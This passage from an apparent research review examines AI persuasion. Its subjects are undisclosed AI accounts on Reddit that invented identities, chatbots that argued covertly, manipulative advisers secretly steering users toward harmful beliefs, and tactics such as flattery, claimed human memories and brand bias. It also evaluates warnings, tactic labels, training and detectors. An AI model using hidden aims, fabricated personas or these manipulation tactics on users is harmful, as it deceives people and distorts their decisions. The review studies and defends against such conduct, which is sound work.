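The accounts rarely just agreed with people. Some disagreement or correction appeared in 93.3% of their comments and some concession in 72.6%, so at least 65.9% contained both. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human comments made no claim to authority, but those comments came from other threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed say a comparison within the same threads is still needed. They also can't tell whether the identity claims changed anyone's mind, because they studied only the text and the archive doesn't show which comments were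 personalised.

### Whether readers suspected an AI

*The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the AI comments changed more minds than human ones and that users didn't know AI had written them. Both claims rest on the Zurich team's unpublished draft. Neither the archive nor Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis of it measures whether users suspected AI.

Users mark a comment that changed their view with a "delta", and publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. But a user can find a comment convincing while suspecting that a machine wrote it. Some forum members later asked how the team could know that the users in these exchanges were human, since other bots could have been taking part too.

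A lack of complaints would also be weak evidence. A reader who doubted that a stranger was a trauma counsellor might have stopped replying or thought it cruel to ask. Most readers probably took the accounts for people, since the forum banned undisclosed automation and earlier research has found that people struggle to tell AI text from human text, but that is still a guess. They could also have doubted a particular story without suspecting AI, or accepted the story and seen that the writer was using it to win the argument.

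Knowing that the writer was an AI might not have made readers warier. In experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people who thought an opposing political argument came from an AI were more open to it, more willing to share it, and less hostile to the other side. A likely reason, cited in the chatbot research agenda *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), is that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. In Friestad and Wright's terms, people see less of a motive to suspect. An account labeled as an AI could no longer use an invented past, but readers might trust it somewhat more.

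### Chatbots that bring in a voter's party

The Reddit comments mixed identity claims with evidence and argument, so we can't tell from them what an identity appeal adds. Sheen (2025) tested group appeals by random assignment in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis. The 867 American participants were 60% Democrats and 40% Republicans. Each rated one policy, either legalising the sale of kidneys or adopting free trade agreements. Some then wrote a paragraph about their own view, while others had a short chat with GPT-4o, which argued for the policy by explaining either why the participant's own party favoured it (the in-group version) or why the other party opposed it (the out-group version).

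Sheen expected the out-group version to work better because people might be drawn to whatever their opponents dislike. But attitudes rose by 0.33 standard deviations after the in-group version and by 0.21 after the out-group version, and hardly changed among people who only wrote a paragraph. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance (p = .09).

Sheen calls the two kinds of message equivalent, but the data don't establish that. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.30 standard deviations, with positive values favouring the in-group version. The advantage of chatting over writing a paragraph was only 0.36, so the choice of group could matter nearly as much as that or not at all.

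Nobody in the experiment heard the same arguments without a party attached. In Sheen's first study, GPT-3.5 argued for kidney markets without party cues, and its advantage over writing a paragraph was 0.42. The participants were different and the model was older, but the comparison doesn't suggest that mentioning a party helped. Giving a party's reasons is closer to an identity-referencing message than to an identity-defining one, so the experiment can't show how a Democrat would react to hearing that real Democrats support free trade.

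Sheen did not measure whether participants noticed the chatbot using their party affiliation. A week later, participants reported how vividly they remembered the chat and wrote down an argument from it. Accurate recall had almost no correlation with attitude change (r = −.01), and vividness had a weak one (r = .12). If that holds elsewhere, asking people what a chatbot told them is a poor way to find out whether it influenced them. After a week, the advantage of chatting had also shrunk to 0.13 and was no longer statistically reliable.

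### Using identity without mentioning it

An AI system can also tailor its arguments to a person without saying so. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the UK discussed political issues with language models told to persuade them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that the project covered more than 42,000 people and 19 models. The models were more persuasive when they packed their answers with facts, but personalising the answers to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect.

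In American survey experiments, Argyle and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a model that adapted its message to the individual was not much more persuasive than one that wrote a single message for everybody. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes the generic version, in which the model wrote the strongest paragraph it could for the opposing side. The main results of both projects concern attitudes, so they don't show whether participants noticed any tailoring.

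These findings are evidence against the idea that an assistant persuades more people by quietly adapting to who they are. They may not apply to shopping, because knowing that a car buyer has a toddler can make an assistant's advice more useful, whereas knowing that someone is a 45-year-old Democrat gives it fewer useful things to add to an argument about tax.

Political identity can also make people harder to persuade. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that argued for higher or lower defence spending by appealing to values, such as national strength or domestic needs. Moderates were more likely to accept the case for cuts. People with strong views, particularly at the ideological extremes, were more likely to resist or become more certain of their existing views. Liberals often countered the case for higher spending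 with arguments about social welfare or war. These results show that some people resisted the chatbots' arguments, but not that they recognised the tactic.

None of these results isolates the effect of an appeal to religion or nationality. In the Google DeepMind experiments, othering correlated with belief change, which is still the best hint that group language helps an AI system persuade. But the model, rather than the experimenters, determined when othering was used.

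### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In most experiments on political persuasion, researchers choose the topic and participants have to discuss it. Outside the laboratory, an assistant with a political aim would have to find a chance to raise politics while users ask for recipes or help with emails. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested such an assistant on 3,160 people.

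Kalla randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same kind of chatbot without the hidden aim. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| Type of persuasion | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes/no policy question |
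|---|---|---|
| Hidden, over eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The effect of the hidden argument may be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, a rough 95% interval would run from −0.05 to 0.12. It would be somewhat narrower if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier views. Even the top of that range is a third of the effect of the open conversation.

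Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The study is the best evidence so far on hidden political argument in ordinary use, since people used the chatbot for their own purposes. But its abstract omits how often the policy came up and whether anyone noticed the chatbot arguing, and both affect how to interpret the 0.034 figure.

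### Low exposure or weak arguments

The hidden chatbot may have failed because it seldom had a chance to argue, or because its arguments had little effect. If people whose chats never touched on the policy didn't change their views at all, the average effect is the share of people who were exposed to the arguments multiplied by the average effect on them.

| Share of users whose chats raised the policy | Implied shift among those users | Compared with the open conversation |
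|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |

A hidden argument could have been almost as persuasive as an open one if only one user in ten brought up the policy, but hidden arguments hardly worked if everyone did.

Time may explain part of the difference. The effect of a hidden argument in the second week had six weeks to fade, whereas the open conversation came at the end. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If about 40% remained here, an initial shift of 0.36 would have faded to 0.14. That is still four times Kalla's figure, so fading alone can't explain the gap if most users encountered the argument at least once.

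Whether an AI hides or reveals its aim seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is in otherwise similar conversations. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this with an AI that argued against conspiracy beliefs. When the researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points. That was an estimated 1.8 points less than in the standard conversation, with an interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more. The Google DeepMind advisers also hid their goals, and they changed many people's minds on public policy when people discussed it with them.

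So secrecy alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, though it does limit what a chatbot can write. An assistant helping with a household budget can slip in a sentence or two about economic policy, but a long argument about it would look odd. In *Just the Facts*, the AI persuaded people far less when it had to do without evidence and reasoned counterarguments. Keeping its replies short made little difference, but the short replies still totaled 588 words per conversation on average, which would be hard to hide in budgeting advice.

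Salvi and colleagues' book experiment gives a rough estimate of how much concealment weakens persuasion, because every shopper in it was exposed to the persuasion. Telling the model to hide its persuasion removed 60% of its gain. If concealment weakened Kalla's chatbot as much, each exposed user would have moved by about 0.14 at first, and a quarter of users would have had to bring up the policy to produce the average of 0.034. If 60% of that effect had also faded by the final survey, closer to 60% of users would have had to bring it up. Selling a novel is not much like arguing about economic policy, so these numbers show only how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

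Some users might also have noticed the chatbot returning to the same argument and discounted it, which could explain part of the result. But people in an openly persuasive conversation can also see that the chatbot is arguing with them, and it moved them by 0.36, so recognition alone shouldn't have eliminated the effect. Catching a chatbot arguing in secret could annoy people more than being argued with openly. Comparing Kalla's three groups can't separate those reactions.

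Low exposure seems the likelier main cause, because hidden advisers do well when the topic is certain to come up. Kalla's design makes it possible to check this. The chatbot waited for users to raise the policy, so its hidden aim could not have affected which users raised it. Comparing users in the first two groups whose chats reached the topic would therefore be fair, and would show how the hidden arguments affected people who encountered them. Asking both groups whether their chatbot had seemed to take sides would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

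The study also tested only one kind of hidden influence. The policy was economic, the chatbot argued against what people already believed, and the design didn't call for it to appeal to their identity. An assistant that flattered people's existing views, or blamed another group for their problems, might do better or worse.

### Biased writing suggestions

A writing assistant can expose people to a political argument far more easily. If it offers to finish someone's sentences about the death penalty and its suggestions favour one side, the writer sees that side's case every few words while thinking about the subject. Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and colleagues have run experiments on assistants like this.

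*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) summarises a recent experiment in which a biased assistant shifted people's attitudes on important social issues, even when the researchers had explicitly warned them about the bias. The researchers had warned people only in general terms, so people still had to notice which way each suggestion leaned when they accepted it.

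Biased suggestions may also work partly because the person is doing the writing. When someone accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of her own essay. She may then treat it as her own view, which she would be less likely to do with a chatbot's argument. An experiment could test this by giving one group the biased suggestions while they write and another group the finished essays to read. If the writers' views shifted more than the readers', accepting the words would matter as well as seeing them.

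Recognising bias may not protect people much either. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence* cites earlier work in which knowing more about AI made people slightly less susceptible to a biased model, but recognising the bias did not. This is clearer evidence than the warning experiment that noticing a bias differs from resisting it, because people who are told about a bias may still fail to see it. The finding doesn't show that recognition never helps, since people who notice a bias may simply agree with the argument.

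*Brief chatbot interactions* reports a related experiment in which people discussed four moral dilemmas with a chatbot, which moved some towards harsher judgments and others towards more lenient ones. The paper suggests that users may not have been aware of the influence. As with the writing assistants, the researchers had chosen the subject, so everyone was exposed to the chatbot's influence. The shifts lasted at least two weeks and even grew, whereas in Sheen's two studies the advantage over the control group shrank within a week, by more than a third in the first and by nearly two-thirds in the second.

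Kalla compared hidden arguments on a topic that users might never raise with an open conversation that they were certain to have. In these experiments, the influence was also subtle, but the subject was certain to come up, and attitudes shifted. This is another reason to suspect that Kalla's hidden chatbot lacked opportunities to persuade. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a sentence that someone adopts as her own may persuade her differently from an argument in a chat.

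### Reaching voters outside an experiment

Kalla's earlier paper with Zhongren Chen and others, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), separates receiving a message from accepting it. A campaign has to achieve both. One of the paper's experiments assigned people to talk to a persuasive chatbot about the minimum wage, immigration or transgender rights and kept them on the page for at least 30 seconds, whereas a real voter can leave at once. According to Simon, the paper puts the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is smaller than the price of generating text would suggest.

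Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI agents to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2% of texts by the firm's own figures. The share of voters who replied would be higher than that if many received several texts. Getting people to start a conversation seems harder than getting them to continue it. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* averaged seven turns, although they could have stopped after two and still been paid.

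Most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI. The texts therefore raise the same question as the Reddit accounts, but a voter who gets a text from a campaign knows that someone wants her vote, even if she thinks a volunteer sent it.

Covert campaigns also struggled to find an audience before the midterms. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, who co-wrote the analysis of the Reddit comments, told CNA that the first challenge is reaching people and that most small operations probably fail to do so. The Zurich team's accounts had reached people easily because they posted in a forum where people ask strangers to argue with them.

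Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. Kalla's result, published eight days later, supports that view. The election is weaker evidence because the polls, which predicted the Democratic victory, would have been right even if an AI had persuaded voters beforehand. Those voters would have given pollsters their new opinions. Experts also cautioned CNA that some interference may not have come to light yet.

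The company behind a popular assistant already has the audience that these campaigns lacked. It could increase exposure by having the assistant bring up a policy unprompted, instead of waiting for users to raise it as Kalla's did. Users might then become suspicious, as Shi and colleagues' participants did when a chatbot asked unexpected personal questions. Researchers could test this by varying how often an assistant introduces the topic and asking users afterwards what they noticed. If each mention shifted attitudes further before users became suspicious, eight weeks with an assistant that waits would be a poor guide to how much one that raises the topic could persuade.

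## Tests of warnings, tactic labels and training

General warnings have done little to protect people so far. "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on shoppers' choice of book, and people who had been warned about a biased writing assistant still moved towards its view. Newer experiments give people more specific help by naming tactics during the conversation or teaching people about them beforehand.

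### Marking tactics as they appear

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested DISARM, a chat interface that points out manipulative tactics as a chatbot uses them. They adapted a harmful adviser from Shen and colleagues' PUPPET experiments and ran it on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In the main experiment, 488 Americans asked it about a topic such as overwork or whether to trust companies with their data, and it secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. Of these, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used DISARM.

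After the adviser's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags appeared on any earlier replies that had used a tactic. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag under it labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on a reply saw the relevant words highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, its possible effect on them and the hidden aim it might serve.

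Everyone rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after sending seven to ten messages. People in the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 3.3 points for DISARM users. Allowing for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3). Both groups also became about 11 points more confident in their answers, so DISARM didn't work by leaving people unsure.

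DISARM users also trusted the adviser less. Their average agreement that it had good intentions was 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 among users of the ordinary chat. The researchers then revealed the hidden aim to both groups and asked them to rate the advice again.

| Rating of the advice (1–7) | Ordinary chat, before → after the reveal | DISARM, before → after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
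| Well-rounded | 4.54 → 3.66 | 3.20 → 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| Would act on at least some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

Even after the reveal, people in the ordinary chat rated the advice more favorably on all five measures than DISARM users had before the reveal. People who have already decided that advice is good may be reluctant to change their minds, which is a reason to warn them early. But Smith and colleagues did not ask people to rate the original statement again after the reveal, so it is unknown whether learning the truth would have undone the 15-point shift.

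Some of the difference in beliefs may also come from people wanting to look sensible. Anyone who has just read that a chatbot is manipulating them has a reason to report that it didn't change their mind.

The researchers sorted all 1,927 messages from DISARM users and found no resistance in 40.5%. Users argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4% and challenged the adviser's motives in only 4.6%. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards the harmful belief (r = .28), but people who found the advice convincing also had less reason to argue. The researchers did not sort messages from the ordinary chats, so the figures don't show whether the tags made people argue more.

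The main experiment compared whole conversations, so it can't show which tactics the tags helped with. In a pilot with 12 people, the first version of the adviser was often so blunt that people recognised the manipulation unaided and had little interest in the explanations, so the researchers made it subtler. One participant said the tags clarified "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Tags probably help most when a tactic is too subtle for people to identify on their own.

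### Briefings and live alerts

DISARM combined an interruption, tags, explanations and a running summary, so its results don't show which part mattered. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) varied when the warning appeared and how much work it required. They randomly assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Everyone used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use a manipulative tactic in 10 of its 28 replies.

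Two groups read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. For two other groups, an animated dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI model detected a tactic. The alert showed the name of the suspected tactic and a question about the reply. One group could dismiss the alert, while the other had to type an answer before continuing. The fifth group got no help.

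Participants could flag any reply they thought manipulative. The researchers also counted how often people followed the chatbot's recommendation after a manipulative reply.

| Group | Followed the recommendation | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live alert, dismissable | 53.7% | 4.3% |
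| Live alert, written answer required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable alert reliably reduced how often people followed the recommendations, by 18 percentage points (rough 95% interval 8 to 28). Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the alert that required an answer to work best. It did worse than the dismissable alert on both measures, though the difference was not reliable. The briefings' effect was close to significant. With only 30 people per group, the experiment was too small to rank the four kinds of help.

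### Different choices, no more flags

The dismissable alert changed people's choices but didn't make them flag more replies or become more aware of manipulation in general. They afterwards rated the presence of manipulative tactics at 3.12 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.51 for people who had no help.

Flagging is a poor measure of noticing here, because most participants (80%) flagged no manipulative reply, and someone who had just seen the dog bark at a reply had little reason to flag it too. The awareness ratings are harder to explain. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so a rise as large as the 1.25 points that DISARM added to ratings of bias is unlikely. One possible explanation is that people heeded some alerts but thought others were mistaken, and so concluded that the dog was oversensitive.

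The results by tactic combine all five groups.

| Tactic | Example | Followed the recommendation | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Compliments the user's approach, then makes a suggestion | 77.0% | 4.0% |
| Claiming human experience | Says it remembers the smell of the bread | 73.3% | 14.0% |
| Sneaking | Adds an unrequested topic as if the user had raised it | 68.0% | 2.0% |
| Harmful advice | Suggests putting client names in a presentation | 60.0% | 2.0% |
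| Brand bias | Praises one hotel warmly and describes another flatly | 29.3% | about 7% (calculated from the other rates) |

People flagged invented memories more than three times as often as compliments. Similarly, Shi and colleagues' interviewees were quicker to suspect a chatbot that did something an assistant shouldn't do than one that was merely agreeable.

The researchers say that flattery strongly shaped choices, but the 77% figure isn't enough to show this, because nobody got the same suggestion without the compliment and many people might have accepted it anyway. The low figure for brand bias is also a poor measure of that tactic's strength, because people had to choose between two named options, whereas for the other tactics they only had to accept or decline a suggestion.

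The clearest sign of where alerts can help comes from a hotel choice. The chatbot favoured a hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than its neighbour. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable alerts. This was only one of ten choices, and it was singled out after the experiment. But the result makes sense because alerted users could compare the prices and ratings, while an alert about flattery gives them nothing similar to check.

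### Training before the conversation

Training could protect people when no warning system is in use. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, then choose the response that a scoring system rates highest. Some exercises deal with persuasion, including one in which players write messages about losing weight that appeal to logic and credibility.

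The experiment had 274 American participants, of whom 141 did the tutorial and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause, and the third helped people book hotels and promoted "Featured" ones.

The tutorial lowered the odds that a chatbot succeeded (odds ratio 0.58). For the money-seeking chatbot, which persuaded 32% of people who had watched the video, that ratio would mean a success rate of about 22%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.99 after adjusting for the type of chatbot. Participants also knew that no real money would change hands.

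People who did the tutorial rated their overall understanding of AI higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. But they did not rate themselves reliably higher on realising when AI was influencing them (5.53 out of 7, compared with 5.42). The gain in self-rated understanding also did not account for their resistance. Fan and colleagues therefore can't say how the tutorial worked. It may have taught people something that the questionnaire did not measure, or just made them more wary for the next few minutes.

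Markus, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions*, trained students to deal with voice assistants such as Alexa. Thirty-six students took an online lesson on why people treat technology as human, and 34 took one on the features that make an assistant seem human, how these can influence people and how to resist. The second lesson's examples included an assistant that prolongs a conversation with praise and questions. Each lesson took about 25 minutes, and students answered the same questions before and after.

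| Self-rating (1–5) | Lesson on human-like technology, before → after | Effect size | Lesson on spotting persuasion, before → after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands how assistants persuade | 3.47 → 3.93 | 0.61 | 3.37 → 4.08 | 0.91 |
| Believes assistants aim to persuade or sell | 2.75 → 3.21 | 0.54 | 2.98 → 3.73 | 0.82 |
| Can recognise their influence | 3.31 → 3.08 | −0.18 (not reliable) | 3.00 → 3.44 | 0.46 |
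| Can avoid their influence | 3.42 → 3.00 | −0.52 | 3.62 → 3.35 | −0.21 (not reliable) |
| Trusts assistants with private information | 2.29 → 1.96 | −0.49 | 2.35 → 1.92 | −0.59 |

Effect sizes are in standard deviations of the change, and negative values mean a decrease. Students who learned why machines seem human became less sure that they could avoid being influenced. Only students taught to spot persuasion felt better able to recognise it afterwards, but they felt no better able to avoid being influenced by it.

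These are weak tests of recognition. Markus and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison and didn't ask students to pick out persuasive messages. Students who have just read that assistants persuade people will probably agree more strongly that they do. The results also don't show whether the students would spot one tactic more easily than another. Fan and colleagues can't separate the tactics either, because each of their chatbots mixed several. The hotel chatbot, for example, combined biased information, scarcity and emotion.

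Neither training study included a delayed test. The students answered the final questions straight after the lesson, and Fan and colleagues' participants used the chatbot in the same session as the tutorial. The DISARM and AI Watchdog studies also lasted a single session. The benefits might fade within days, and people who see alerts every day might start to dismiss them without reading them.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

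None of these experiments measured both hit rates and false alarms among users, so their results only hint at whether people got better at judging advice or just became warier.

Every adviser in the DISARM experiment was manipulative, so people who rejected all advice would have looked well protected. There is weak evidence that DISARM users became more distrustful of AI assistants in general. Their average score for the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 out of 7 before the experiment to 4.18 by the end. Among people who used the ordinary chat, it fell only from 4.60 to 4.54, although both groups had learned about the manipulation by then. Three other attitudes to AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

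Poonsiriwong and colleagues calculated flagging rates, their main measure, only for replies scripted to be manipulative. Participants also made some choices after honest replies. Comparing these with the choices made after manipulative replies would show whether people shown dismissable alerts had become more selective or just said no more often.

Fan and colleagues came closest to testing judgment, because they included a real charity as well as a chatbot that resembled a scam. Success rates fell for all three chatbots, and the researchers conclude that the tutorial makes people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether manipulative or legitimate. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial offered more to the charity ($71.81 versus $62.45) and less to the money-seeker ($43.18 versus $60.82) than those who hadn't. This is weak evidence of discernment, because it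 covers only people whom the chatbot had already persuaded, and just 11 of them had done the tutorial before meeting the money-seeker.

People who did the tutorial also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, which suggests that the tutorial didn't make them distrust everything. But the chatbot used biased information to promote its "Featured" hotels, so the higher rating isn't clearly more accurate.

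A fairer test would give some people an honest adviser and others a manipulative one, then give half of each group the warning or training. If the warning or training helps, it should reduce the manipulative adviser's influence without reducing the honest one's. A test of DISARM would also need to put false tags on some honest replies, because any tool that detects tactics from text will make mistakes.

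### Detectors that make mistakes

DISARM's tags came from the adviser model itself, which had to choose any tactic it would use, and the aim it would serve, before each reply. The interface then displayed that plan. An outside company would not have such access to a product designed to manipulate people. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed only moderately on the tactics in 100 replies (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier's agreement with them was only 0.01 to 0.11.

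The warnings in the Watchdog experiment relied on a classifier. For people who got dismissable alerts, it flagged about 87% of the manipulative replies, but also about 23% of the others, or four per person. That gives a d′ of about 1.9, better than Ben's 1.39 in the earlier example. When the researchers read a sample of the replies meant to be free of manipulation, they found a manipulative tactic in only 2%, so most of the alerts on those replies were probably mistakes.

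About a third of the alerts were therefore false, even though more than a third of the chatbot's replies were manipulative. If only one reply in twenty were manipulative, about five in six of the same classifier's alerts would be false. Users might learn to ignore the alerts, or start to distrust an assistant that had not manipulated them.

### Awareness under the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if they have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". This distortion must lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" someone "significant harm". Evidence that users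 didn't notice a tactic could help to show that it was subliminal or that their decision was poorly informed, and a randomised comparison could show that it changed what people decided. Neither would establish significant harm, and a worse hotel or a 15-point change in a rating probably doesn't qualify. Evidence that users did notice a tactic wouldn't rule out a breach either, because recital 29 of the Act, which helps explain the ban, also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist.
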